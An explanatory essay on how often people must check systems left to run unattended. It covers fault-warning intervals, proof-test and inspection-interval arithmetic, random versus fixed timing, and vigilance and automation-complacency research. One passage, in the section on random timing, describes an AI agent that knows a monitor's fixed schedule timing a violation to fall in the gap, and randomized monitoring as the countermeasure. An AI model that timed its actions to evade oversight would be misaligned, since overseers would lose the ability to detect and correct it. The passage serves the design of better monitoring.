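# Intermittent Human Oversight of Complex Autonomous Systems

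## What intermittent human oversight is and when it can be fast enough

Intermittent human oversight means that people leave a system unwatched for long stretches and check it at set times, at random, or when something prompts them to. A waterworks pump runs all week and a mechanic checks it on Mondays. A spacecraft coasts for months between sessions with its controllers. Some cargo ships sail with nobody in the engine room, and software agents built on language models work for hours before a person reads what they did. These systems are autonomous in that they carry on without a person's instruction for each step. The complex ones have so many interacting parts that people can seldom identify the cause of a problem directly from its symptoms.

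Owners leave machines unattended for several reasons, the most obvious being cost. Staffing one seat day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before holidays and sick leave. The people who could fill it usefully are often the few who also know how to repair the machine. Radiation, heat and fumes keep people out of places where equipment runs well enough. Distance can also prevent supervision. NASA's guidance for software engineers gives the example of interplanetary missions, where long communication delays may prevent controllers from intervening as events happen. Other processes are too fast for any human to supervise, such as a car's fuel injection, an example given in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025). Spending more can buy more visits when the owner is saving on wages, but it does much less to overcome distance or speed.

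### Five arrangements

People use "human oversight" to mean at least five different arrangements, all of which could apply to a single pump. Under continuous watching, an operator watches the gauges for the whole shift. Under approval of each action, the pump's controller waits for a person to approve each change of speed. With on-call response, the operators go home, and a sensor on the bearing calls an engineer when the temperature passes a limit. With scheduled inspection, a mechanic comes every Monday whether or not anything seems wrong. In an audit after the event, an engineer reads the logs at the end of the quarter or after the pump has seized.

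Each of these leaves a different gap. If the approver is absent, the work waits and nothing goes ahead unapproved, but an approval step doesn't catch a worn bearing, because wear isn't an action that needs approval. The alarm can bring a person within minutes, but only for faults that somebody foresaw and fitted a sensor for. A mechanic on a Monday round may catch faults that no designer thought of, but possibly not until a week after they appear. The audit comes too late to save this pump but may save the next one.

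Most installations combine several of these. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of an AI system through monitoring and intervention. Its planning template includes a line for whether the monitoring is continuous, scheduled or triggered by an event. The paper also describes layers of oversight that work at different speeds. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a faulty AI report for one patient, while a system designer looks across many cases for a slow drift in accuracy and retrains the model.

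The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, emphasizes the first of those layers. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes real-time supervision as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before the system's output takes effect. This argument works well for a decision on a welfare claim, which can wait in a queue until somebody has read it. It applies poorly to physical wear, where there is no finished output to hold back and the damage builds up whether or not anyone is monitoring it.

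### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood think that regulators and engineers confuse control with oversight. By control they mean the technical limits and human decisions that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight either happens after the event or belongs to management and governance, and it is meant to detect failures, remedy them and give people reasons to avoid the next one. A cut-out switch that stops the pump at 90 degrees is control, while the Monday inspection is oversight. The inspection prevents a seizure only because the mechanic also has the authority and the tools to shut the pump down. More generally, Manheim and Homewood say that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some form of control.

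The distinction between oversight and control depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as Manheim and Homewood concede. A quality inspector at the end of a production line is an overseer if the inspector and the line count as separate systems, but part of the control mechanism if they count as one. Gaube and colleagues and the EDPS use the terms differently, counting the power to intervene as part of oversight. The distinction is still worth keeping because it exposes approval that is only a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to confirm a computed decision in a process that was not designed to respect their judgment. Such a person satisfies a rule that requires a human in the loop (someone through whom each decision must pass) but controls very little.

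When a machine runs unattended, control either remains in the machine or depends on a person arriving in time to exercise it.

### The timeline of a fault

Suppose grit gets into the pump's bearing and scores the metal. The fault has started, but there is no sign of it yet. Later the bearing begins to run hot, and from then on a person with a thermometer could find the fault. Maintenance engineers call this moment P, for potential failure, and the moment the machine stops doing its job F, for functional failure. Assetivity's *Introduction to the PF interval* uses such a bearing as its example, with P when inspectors could first measure 65 degrees and F when the bearing seizes. P depends on the instrument and the alarm level as well as on the metal, so a more sensitive technique moves P earlier and lengthens the useful warning. Some faults have no P in normal running. A spare pump that will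 not start looks the same as one that will until somebody tests it, and engineers call this a hidden failure.

After P, a person has to notice the heat, work out what it means and do something about it. The detection delay is the time from the start of the fault until a person knows of it. The time to harm is the time from the start of the fault until nobody can prevent or undo the damage.

Nuclear regulators have broken down the later steps with unusual care, because some plants rely on staff who leave the control room during a fire and work valves and breakers by hand. The timeline in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) begins with a period of fire growth that may go undetected. After detection comes diagnosis time, when operators evaluate the evidence and decide to act. During implementation time, the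 crew has to find the procedure, collect tools and protective clothing, travel to the location, do the work and check that it had the intended effect. This timeline assumes a crew on site. If the crew is at home, the journey can take longer than all the other steps combined, and the response can't begin until somebody looks at the plant.

### The time condition

Intermittent oversight can prevent harm from a fault only if

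*wait for the next look + time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm.*

The wait runs from the start of the fault to the first check that could reveal it, so it includes any time when the fault exists but no instrument can detect it. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues describe the same problem in spacecraft as a race between the spreading effects of a failure and the response to it. They insist on timing the whole sequence of detection, diagnosis, decision and response. A ten-minute repair can still come too late if the diagnosis takes a day.

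Two invented cases show that the condition can hold for one system and fail for another. In the first, a pump bearing takes six weeks to go from the first scratch to seizure, and a mechanic inspects it weekly. In the second, a trading program that runs around the clock develops a bug and loses $50 every second. Its owner reviews it once a day and can absorb a loss of $500,000, which the program reaches in about 2.8 hours.

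| Step | Pump bearing, weekly inspection | Trading program, daily review |
|---|---|---|
| Fault exists, nothing shows | 14 days | none |
| Longest wait for the next look | 7 days | 24 hours |
| Notice | same visit | 5 minutes |
| Understand | 1 day | 20 minutes |
| Act | 5 days (order and fit the part) | 5 minutes |
| Total | 27 days | 24 hours 30 minutes |
| Time to harm | 42 days | 2 hours 47 minutes |

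The schedule leaves 15 days to spare before the pump seizes. The mechanic can miss the heat on two Mondays in a row and the new bearing will still go in on day 41. A third miss delays the repair to day 48, six days after the pump seizes.

Whether weekly visits are safe depends heavily on when the heat appears. Suppose the bearing stays cool until day 32. Ten days then remain before it fails, and the repair takes six, so the mechanic has to come within four. If the heat is equally likely to appear at any point between two rounds, the weekly visit is in time in only four cases out of seven. The scheme is no longer reliably safe, even though the bearing still takes six weeks to fail and the mechanic still comes every Monday. The usual advice is therefore to base the inspection interval on the warning period, not on the life of the part. Reliabilityweb's *On-Condition Task Interval Determination*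 gives half the time from P to F as a common rule. Maintworld's *Maximizing the P-F Interval Through Condition-Based Maintenance* adds that the time left after the last inspection has to be long enough to plan the repair as well as to carry it out.

The trading program fails the test by a wide margin. If the bug appears just after a review, the program loses $4.3 million by the next one. The owner is in time only if the bug appears in the last two and a quarter hours or so before a review, which is about one chance in ten. With hourly reviews the program would pass, since 90 minutes of losses at $50 a second comes to $270,000.

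But the owner chose the $500,000 limit. When every second costs money, the time to harm is the tolerable loss divided by the rate of loss, so an owner who will tolerate only $10,000 has 200 seconds. No review schedule can meet that limit, because more frequent reviews shorten only the wait for the next review. Understanding the problem and acting on it would still take 25 minutes, even if someone watched the system constantly. Manheim and Homewood use the term "speed mismatch" for cases like this, where harm arrives in less time than a person needs to understand and react.

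The time to harm can also be longer than it looks if people can reverse the damage. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud that staff miss as it happens but catch in time to reverse the transaction. In that case, the deadline is the last moment when the bank can recover the money.

Meeting the condition on paper is a weak guarantee because all the times on the left-hand side are estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds within the available time in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. To call it reliable, analysts need evidence that different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. The Commission therefore wants a time margin beyond the demonstrated time. If a crew takes 15 minutes in a drill and has 30 minutes before it is too late to prevent damage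 to the plant, the margin is 100 percent. The Commission's staff found no data for deriving the right margin and convened a panel of six experts in 2004. The published guidance warns against treating a factor of two as a general rule.

A response can also fail for reasons other than lack of time. Johnson and colleagues treat its effectiveness as a chain of probabilities: that the detector can pick up this kind of failure, that it does so, that the diagnosis is right, that the decision is right, and that the response works before the damage is done. If each of these five steps had a 90% chance of success, the whole response would succeed about 59% of the time.

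### Safe states

Some machines can enter a safe state by themselves, meaning a condition they can hold without harm until a person arrives. This removes the deadline for a human response, or at least extends it a great deal.

Spacecraft engineers have long relied on this idea. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) recommends that a vehicle in free flight always have a safe mode as its default response to any detected failure for which it has no prepared remedy. A vehicle in safe mode might point its solar panels at the sun to maintain power, and it must still accept commands and send the data that the ground requests. Controllers can then take the time they need to work out what happened.

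Whether intermittent oversight is fast enough depends on what the vehicle is doing. It can protect a spacecraft during years of cruising but may be too slow for a few minutes at either end of the flight. NASA warns that during powered ascent, a fault in propulsion, navigation or control generally becomes critical too quickly for the ground or even an onboard crew to intervene, so the vehicle must detect the fault and reconfigure itself automatically. In the last phase of a docking, there are only seconds to intervene.

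A safe state also lets people respond to a failure before they understand it. Johnson and colleagues mention a nuclear plant that shows the effects of a failure whose cause nobody can identify. Operators can shut the plant down, which interrupts service but does not threaten life or property. Lost service is still a real harm, and false alarms cause it too.

For the trading program, the equivalent is a loss limit. When losses reach $10,000, the program cancels its open orders, sells what it holds and stops, which makes the daily review adequate. The sale may push the loss somewhat past the limit, but stopping without selling would not be safe, because a program that still holds a large position loses money whenever the market moves against it. Even a safe state may not last forever, so the owner has to compare how long the machine can hold it with how long a person takes to arrive, understand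 the situation and act.

All of this assumes that the machine can detect its own problems, since an undetected problem will not trigger a safe state. The EDPS calls it a flawed assumption that automated systems will hand over to a person when they meet a situation they cannot handle, because many have no reliable measure of their own limits. It cites the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

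Someone also has to find out that the machine has stopped. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that responds to failure by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This design relies on someone, such as a passenger, noticing that the car has stopped. If the operator then uses the same car for deliveries with nobody inside, it may wait at the roadside unnoticed, so the operator needs another way to find out.

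## How often a person has to look

The owner of a spare pump discovers a hidden failure either by testing the pump or by needing it, and which happens first depends largely on the time between tests. Engineers who design protective equipment for chemical plants and oil wells face this problem constantly, because their shut-off valves and trip switches stand idle nearly all the time. Their basic result takes a few lines of arithmetic, but much of the work is in correcting it for tests that miss faults and for faults that need attention before the next test.

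### Half the interval

Suppose the spare pump fails at a constant rate of λ failures a year, and a mechanic starts it every T years to see whether it runs. Engineers call this a proof test. A failure that begins just after a test stays hidden for almost the whole interval, and one that begins just before the next test stays hidden for almost no time. If it is equally likely to begin at any point, it stays hidden for T/2 on average. With λ failures a year, each hidden for T/2 years, the share of time when the pump could not work is

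*unavailability ≈ λT/2.*

This is also the chance that the pump fails to start in an emergency, if emergencies come at times unrelated to the tests. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, calls it the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen's *Reliability Analysis*, a text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives it more formally. The probability that the device has failed by time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small, and the average of λt between 0 and T is λT/2. This approximation works while λT stays below about 0.1 and each repair makes the device as good as new.

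A pump that fails once in ten years on average has a λ of 0.1. With yearly tests it is out of action about 5% of the time, and with monthly tests about 0.4%. The exact figure for yearly tests is 4.8%, and this interval is about the longest for which the shortcut is accurate enough. With tests only once every ten years, the shortcut would give 50% and the exact formula 37%, because a pump that has already failed cannot fail again.

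Safety standards work backwards from the allowed unavailability to how often a system must be tested. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, requires plants to set the frequency of proof tests by calculating the unavailability, according to the clause quoted in Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*. IEC 61508 sorts protective functions that are seldom needed into four levels. The lowest allows an unavailability of 1% to 10%, and the next allows 0.1% to 1%. The pump with yearly tests meets the lowest level. To reach the next one, the mechanic would have to test it at least every 73 days.

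The half-interval covers only the time when nobody knows about the failure. If the plant keeps running during the repair, the repair time counts too. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a safety valve in a subsea oil well. The operator tests it every six months, but a repair takes a month because somebody has to hire a rig. Hidden failures leave the well unprotected about 1.8% of the time, and the wait for repairs adds another 0.6%.

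The interval also has to be short compared with the time between emergencies. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes the aim as finding failures through testing before they show up in a real emergency. Its rule of thumb is that the expected number of emergencies between tests should be far below one. If the main pump breaks down twice a year, testing the spare once a year achieves little, because most of the spare's failures will come to light during those breakdowns first.

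### What a test cannot reveal

Tests can miss hidden failures, which the discussion so far has ignored. Running a spare pump for a minute shows that the motor turns, but not that the pump can hold full pressure for a day. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that tests reveal every hidden failure overly optimistic for many applications, because pushing a live process into a dangerous condition to see whether the protection responds is often impractical or dangerous. Even a test that moves a valve through its full travel is typically only about 70% effective, according to Valve Magazine (2017), and may be much less effective when the valve has to shut tightly.

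Engineers call the share of failures that a test can reveal its coverage. The remaining failures stay hidden until somebody overhauls the device or an emergency exposes them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, therefore split the failure rate in two and apply the half-interval rule to each part. With coverage C and an overhaul every L years,

*unavailability ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2.*

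For the pump with 0.1 failures a year, the formula gives these results:

| Tests | Coverage | Overhaul | Unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 100% | not needed | 5% |
| Yearly | 80% | every 10 years | 14% |
| Monthly | 80% | every 10 years | 10.3% |
| Yearly | 95% | every 10 years | 7.3% |
| Yearly | 80% | every 5 years | 9% |

Testing the pump monthly instead of yearly adds 110 tests in a decade and lowers its unavailability by less than four percentage points. One extra overhaul in the same decade would lower it more, as would a better yearly test. Failures that no test can reveal contribute 10% unavailability alone, so even hourly tests would not bring the pump near the 1% that the second safety level requires.

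HSE's example of a shut-off valve shows the same floor, using figures that HSE calls illustrative. The valve fails 0.016 times a year, and the plant stops for a full test only every four years, which gives an unavailability of 3.2%. Operators can also test part of the valve's function without stopping the plant by moving it a short way and back. In the example, this partial test reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid but not a valve that fails to close completely. Testing this way every three months lowers the unavailability to 1.5%, and testing every hour would lower it only to 1.4%.

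Owners sometimes use the improvement to save money rather than to make the plant safer. In a second strategy that Rausand and Lundteigen describe, the owner adds partial tests and lengthens the interval between full ones, which saves the cost of shutdowns and leaves the calculated unavailability unchanged. On HSE's figures, the interval between full tests could grow from four years to almost nine. The only justification for the longer interval would then be the estimated coverage of the partial test.

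### Reviews that sometimes miss

A test with 80% coverage, in the sense used so far, finds the same 80% of faults every time. A human reviewer may instead be able to find any fault but sometimes overlook one, with another chance to catch it at the next review.

Let each review catch an existing fault with probability p, independently of earlier reviews. The fault waits T/2 on average for the first review. The expected number of reviews up to and including the successful one is 1/p, so there are 1/p − 1 misses on average, and each adds a full interval. The expected detection delay is

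*T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).*

A reviewer who catches every fault finds each one, on average, half a review interval after it appears. If the reviewer catches half the faults present at each review, the average delay rises to one and a half intervals, or ten and a half days for weekly reviews. If the reviewer catches a quarter, the delay is three and a half intervals. The catch rate has to come from measurements of real reviewers doing the task in question.

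Rausand and Lundteigen mention that engineers use "coverage" both for a fixed share of faults and for a chance of detection at each test, but they don't pursue the difference. It matters a great deal when choosing a test interval, because more frequent tests help much more if coverage is a chance of detection. If each test of the spare pump has an 80% chance of detecting a fault, yearly tests leave the pump unavailable about 7.5% of the time, and monthly tests about 0.6%. If the tests can only ever detect a fixed 80% of faults, the figures are 14% and 10.3%.

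Human reviews usually fall in between, because the same person with the same checklist tends to miss the same things. Suppose half of all faults are easy, with a 90% chance of detection at each review, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The first review catches 50% of faults on average, and putting p = 0.5 into the formula gives an expected delay of 1.5 intervals. The true average is about 5.1 intervals, nearly all of it due to the hard faults. The first review removes most of the easy faults, so 90% of the remaining faults are hard, and the second review catches only 18% of all that remain. A manager who measured the reviewer's detection rate on new faults would badly overestimate how many more a second review by the same person would catch.

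A second device has a similar weakness, because one cause can disable both. If the owner installs two spare pumps and the mechanic tests both once a year, the chance that both are dead at a given moment is (λT)²/3, or about 0.3%, provided they fail independently. Lundteigen estimates that 1% to 10% of hidden failures disable several devices at once in typical cases. At 10%, the chance that both pumps are dead more than doubles, to about 0.8%. Maintenance itself can cause such failures, as in one of her examples, where two pressure sensors read wrongly because technicians calibrated both with the same faulty procedure. She recommends protecting the plant with two different technologies. Similarly, a review by a different person or a different kind of check can help more than another review by the same person.

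### Faults that give warning

A spare pump that has failed stays failed, so even a late test will find the fault. A worn bearing shows signs of wear for a while and then seizes, so an inspection has to come before then to prevent the failure. The delay-time model covers this second kind of fault. *An asymptotical method to estimate the parameters of a deteriorating system* (2013) uses a version with two random periods, one from the last repair to the first damage and another from damage to failure. The owner repairs the machine at the first inspection after the damage begins or when it fails, whichever comes first.

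If inspections come every T days and a fault gives h days of usable warning, with h shorter than T, the chance that an inspection catches the fault in time is h/T. Usable warning is the length of the warning minus the time needed for the repair. The pump bearing gave four days of usable warning, so a weekly visit caught it in time in only four cases out of seven.

If the warning period is longer than the interval between inspections, at least one inspection will fall within it, but the mechanic may still miss the fault. If each inspection independently has a probability p of finding the fault, the chance that at least one of n inspections finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The common advice to inspect at half the warning period gives the mechanic two chances. Two inspections catch 99% of faults at p = 0.9, but only 75% at p = 0.5. A mechanic with p = 0.5 would need seven inspections within the warning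 period to catch 99%.

Warnings also vary in length, and some are much shorter than the average. In an extreme case, the window follows the same exponential pattern as the failures of the spare pump, so many windows are very short and a few are very long. Even a flawless inspector who visits at intervals of half the average window will then miss about 21% of faults. An owner who knows only the average should therefore inspect more often than the rule suggests.

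The owner can use the results of each inspection to schedule the next one instead of keeping a fixed interval. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) does this for a system in which several kinds of damage may be growing at once. The wait shortens with each additional kind of damage and as the worst of them approaches its limit. For example, if the longest wait is 100 days, each kind of damage reduces it by 10%, and two kinds are present with the worse one halfway to its limit, the next inspection comes after about 40 days. The wait is never shorter than the time the crew needs to prepare. The method reduces visits to healthy machines but relies more on the accuracy of each inspection, because a mechanic who misses a crack also delays the visit that might have found it.

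### The cheapest interval

Shorter intervals cost more in reviews and less in undetected faults. Suppose each review costs c, faults start at a rate of λ a year, and an undetected fault costs k a year for as long as it lasts. The yearly cost is then

*c/T + λkT/2.*

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives c/T² = λk/2, so the cheapest interval is

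*T = √(2c/(λk)).*

If a water pipe springs a hidden leak once in ten years, the leak wastes $1,000 of water a day, and a review costs $200, the cheapest schedule is a review every 38 days. The total cost is about $3,800 a year, half for reviews and half for lost water. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss rate, so the loss rate has to quadruple before it pays to review twice as often. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%, and so does setting the interval from an estimate of the leak rate that is wrong by a factor of four. If a review catches an existing leak with probability p, a leak runs for an average of 1/p − 1/2 intervals instead of half an interval. At p = 0.5, the best interval falls from 38 days to 22.

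A failed safety valve does no harm until there is an emergency. For a protective device, k is therefore the expected loss rate, which is the rate of emergencies multiplied by the loss from an accident.

The interval with the lowest average cost may still be unacceptable. If the trading program that loses $50 a second develops one bug a year and a review costs $100, the formula gives a review about every three hours. A bug that starts just after a review then loses about $560,000 before the next one, and about $90,000 more while the owner works out what to do. The owner can absorb only $500,000. The formula doesn't account for ruin, so the owner has to use the time to harm to set an upper limit on the interval before looking for the cheapest one.

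### Fixed or random timing

Checks at unpredictable times take longer on average to find a fault than equally frequent checks at fixed intervals. If a check happens every T days, the mean time from the start of a fault to the next check is T/2 days. If checks happen at random, averaging one every T days, and the chance of a check in the next hour is always the same however recent the last one was, the mean time is T days. It doubles because the random gaps are uneven and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. The gap in which a fault begins averages 2T days, and on average half of it is still to come.

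Physical wear does not depend on when inspections happen, so randomizing their timing only delays detection. Random timing helps against people or programs that can choose when to act. Suppose a theft takes half a week to complete. Under a fixed weekly check, a thief who starts just after the inspector leaves is never caught in the act, while one who ignores the schedule is caught half the time. Random checks at the same average rate catch the theft about 39% of the time, whenever it starts. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) builds this unpredictability into a timetable for five inspectors. The gaps between visits to each site average five days, and the planner rejects any timetable whose gaps differ from a memoryless pattern by more than a statistical test allows.

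A schedule can be partly regular and partly random. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares schedules for several automated monitors that share a fixed total number of looks. If the monitors take turns at regular moments, the longest gap between looks is as short as possible, but an agent that knows the schedule can time a violation to fit the gap. The paper recommends that the monitors still take turns, but that each look at a random moment within its slot, which limits the gap to two slots. The same plan works for one inspector who visits at a random moment every week.

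| Schedule, one check per T on average | Mean delay | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.50 T | T |
| Random moment in each slot | 0.58 T | just under 2T |
| Memoryless | T | no limit |

Inspecting at a random moment within each slot lengthens the mean delay by only a sixth, but the timing is still partly predictable. If the slots are weekly, anyone who sees the inspector leave on Monday knows there will be no more inspections that week. Only memoryless timing prevents this, but it occasionally leaves very long gaps, and about one fault in seven goes uninspected for longer than 2T.

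Random visits are also hard to staff. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes the difficulty of having employees do a task at random times without paying for a lot of idle time. It also describes an automated process as preferable for choosing the times, since a guard who chooses them may fall into a pattern.

### How people space their own looks

An operator watching a panel of gauges usually decides from moment to moment where to look next. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a study for NASA, began from a theorem in communication engineering. The theorem implies that an observer can reconstruct a signal whose highest frequency is W cycles a second by sampling it at least 2W times a second. A tank level whose fastest rise and fall takes 20 minutes therefore needs checking at least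 every ten minutes.

Under the theory, each look takes longer when the needle has a wide range and the observer needs a precise value, because there is more information to take in. Multiplying the number of looks per second by the seconds per look gives the share of the observer's time that a gauge takes up. A needle that swings once every ten seconds needs a look every five seconds. If each look takes one second, five such gauges fill the observer's time.

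Most operators only want to know whether a signal is within its limits and don't need to reconstruct it. Senders and colleagues call this check-reading. In their account, uncertainty about a gauge grows after each look because the process changes and the observer forgets, and the observer looks again when the probability that the reading is out of bounds passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the burden of looking and the consequences of missing something. The observer therefore looks again sooner after a reading close to the limit.

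Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, describes the experiment. The observers watched four voltmeters whose needles moved at random, each with a different bandwidth, and pressed a button when a voltage passed a set level, while the experimenters recorded their eye movements. At first people looked in all sorts of patterns, and a beginner might look at each meter in turn, clockwise. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the theory predicted. They seemed to have learned how each meter behaved without being able to report it.

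That agreement supports the theorem less than it appears to. Senders and colleagues point out that in earlier work with four signals, the observers were check-reading and did not need to reconstruct the signals. The signals had equal power and the same limits, so the number of looks had to be proportional to bandwidth under either theory. This would not have held if the signals' power or limits had differed.

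Other experiments that Moray reviews gave different results. Hamilton did not find the pattern in a closely related task and suggested that it appears only when observers work near the limit of their capacity. With effort to spare, they invent conscious strategies that fit the signals less well. When Moray, Synnock and Richards let operators control how fast the information came, the operators settled on looking at fixed intervals. Deliberate judgment also seems a poor guide to timing. Moray summarizes research on people as intuitive statisticians as showing that they give too much weight to early events, judge variability badly and wait too long before they decide. Practice corrects much of this, but a mechanic who meets a bad bearing once in several years has far less to learn from than Senders's observers, who had hours of practice with needles that moved all the time.

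Each look in the voltmeter experiment took only a glance. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) uses payoff to decide how long a supervisor should wait between samples of a process when each sample allows the supervisor to reset the controls. With his method, preposterior analysis, the supervisor estimates the value of a sample before taking it. The supervisor works out the best response to each possible result and averages the gain over all the results. Sampling again is worthwhile when that average gain exceeds the cost of the sample. In a simple case, the process wanders at random after each reset, and the expected squared error grows in proportion to the time since the last sample. The total cost then has the same form as the cost of reviews and undetected leaks, which gives the same square root.

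Sheridan and Rouse (1972) then tested people against such an optimum in *Supervisory sampling and control*. Subjects predicted a randomly fluctuating signal at their own pace, choosing how far ahead to predict before they sampled again. They were penalized for each sample and for the squared difference between prediction and signal. The subjects departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways, including a reluctance to choose a long interval even when it was best. They were apparently unwilling to rely on the limit to how wrong a prediction can become when a signal keeps returning to its average. Beyond a certain point, waiting longer adds little error and avoids the penalty for another sample.

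Sheridan and Rouse also worked out which beliefs about the signal would have made each person's choices nearly optimal, and measured the person's error as the gap between those beliefs and the real signal. This helps identify what to correct. An operator who overestimates how fast a process drifts needs better information about the process, because advice to look less often would not correct the mistaken belief. Looking too often wastes effort but does little harm when the operator has only one process to attend to. When there are many, it takes attention away from something else.

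### What the calculations take for granted

All these formulas need a failure rate, and a single owner seldom sees enough failures to measure it. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a device that averages two hidden failures per million hours and is tested once a year. On average, it would pass about 56 tests before one found a failure. A site with 25 such devices would find a failure roughly every second year. Many owners therefore rely on manufacturers' figures. Lundteigen warns that these exclude systematic faults, because the manufacturer cannot know how a customer will install and use the product. Placing a working smoke detector on the wrong part of the ceiling is one such fault. She expects that systematic faults may contribute the most to failures in practice. An error in the failure rate has a limited effect on the choice of the cheapest interval, but a much larger effect on whether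 a system meets a safety target. If the true rate is four times the assumed one, an unavailability of 5% becomes nearly 20%.

The failure rate also has to stay constant. Lundteigen describes it as roughly constant only in the middle of a device's life, after manufacturing defects have shown up and before parts wear out. A test interval that was adequate when a pump was five years old may be too long when it is twenty. Software fits the model poorly at any age. A bug can be present from release, and a test that missed it will miss it again if repeated. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes the unavailability measure as oriented mainly towards hardware. The paper models software as having a constant chance of failure each time it has to act, regardless of the time since the last test. Each update may change that chance, and the same is true of AI agents.

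Finally, the formulas treat faults as independent of the inspection schedule. Inspections sometimes cause faults, and a fault caused by one inspection stays hidden until the next, twice as long as the average assumed in λT/2. People also adapt to a schedule they know. A crew that cleans the filters every Sunday evening will pass every Monday inspection, and the mechanic's records will show clean filters even though the machine runs with dirty ones most of the week.

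## What a reviewer notices, and what repetition does to attention

The formulas for repeated reviews treat p, the reviewer's chance of catching a fault, as fixed. In practice, p changes during a single sitting and depends on what the reviewer has come to expect of the machine. Someone who reads a week of logs in one go, or approves a software agent's commands all afternoon, has much more time to get bored than a mechanic who spends five minutes at a pump on Monday.

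### Watching for rare events

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He asked people to watch a six-inch pointer move around a plain white dial, one step a second, and to report whenever it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. Shalev describes several versions of the test in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Those who watched without a break missed many more skips after the first 30 minutes and did not recover. The break restored performance completely.

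Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's data, the loss over the first half-hour was about 10 percent. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that most later studies find the same pattern, a steep early loss followed by a plateau or a gentler decline.

Researchers still disagree about why people report fewer faults the longer they watch. People may become worse at telling a fault from normal operation, or they may see faults as well as before but want more certainty before reporting them. They may also have lapses, when they briefly stop paying attention. One study found all three changes, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that later studies with the same method found solid evidence only for the extra caution and the lapses. The cause affects the choice of remedy, since a rest may do little for someone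 who sees a fault but doesn't think it worth reporting.

Some of Mackworth's results suggest that motivation matters. In one version, people watched the clock while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the only message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. In another version, the watchers had been warned to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, but the warning made no difference.

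The decline can also distract from how well people did at the start. Teichner (1972) compared 37 vigilance studies that used simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people could detect the signals initially. A reviewer who catches 95% of problems at first and later drops to 85% is still a much better safeguard than one who only ever catches 20%.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

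Mackworth's watchers had no machine to rely on. When a machine does most of the checking and is usually right, people check it less, which researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described their results as the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

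Twenty-four adults worked in a computer-simulated cockpit. They kept a target centered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. When the computer missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. The experimenters told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable.

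For one group, the computer's detection rate was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the group, and nine of 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring for the last two blocks.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, the group whose computer's performance varied caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the computer missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate stayed low in the group whose computer performed consistently. When the automation stopped working entirely, the group with the consistent computer improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

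The computer's error rate seemed to matter less than its consistency. People who had to find seven malfunctions that the computer had missed in each block did not detect a significantly larger share than people who had to find two. The researchers had predicted that variation would help, on the theory that people who see a machine behave the same way every time form an opinion of it early and stop revising it. However, only about six people worked at each constant rate, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two rates.

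Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) found that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very well, whatever the computer's record. This suggests that complacency is partly a decision about where to direct attention. A person with two other jobs takes time away from the one that seems to be running well on its own.

A real automated system may fail only once in a long period. Molloy and Parasuraman tested this case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). More participants detected the one failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten. This held for people with a simple monitoring task and for people who monitored a complex display alongside other work. Those who had only the complex display did equally well in both periods. A task seems able to hold attention if it is demanding enough and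 the person has nothing else to do.

Experience gives little protection against complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

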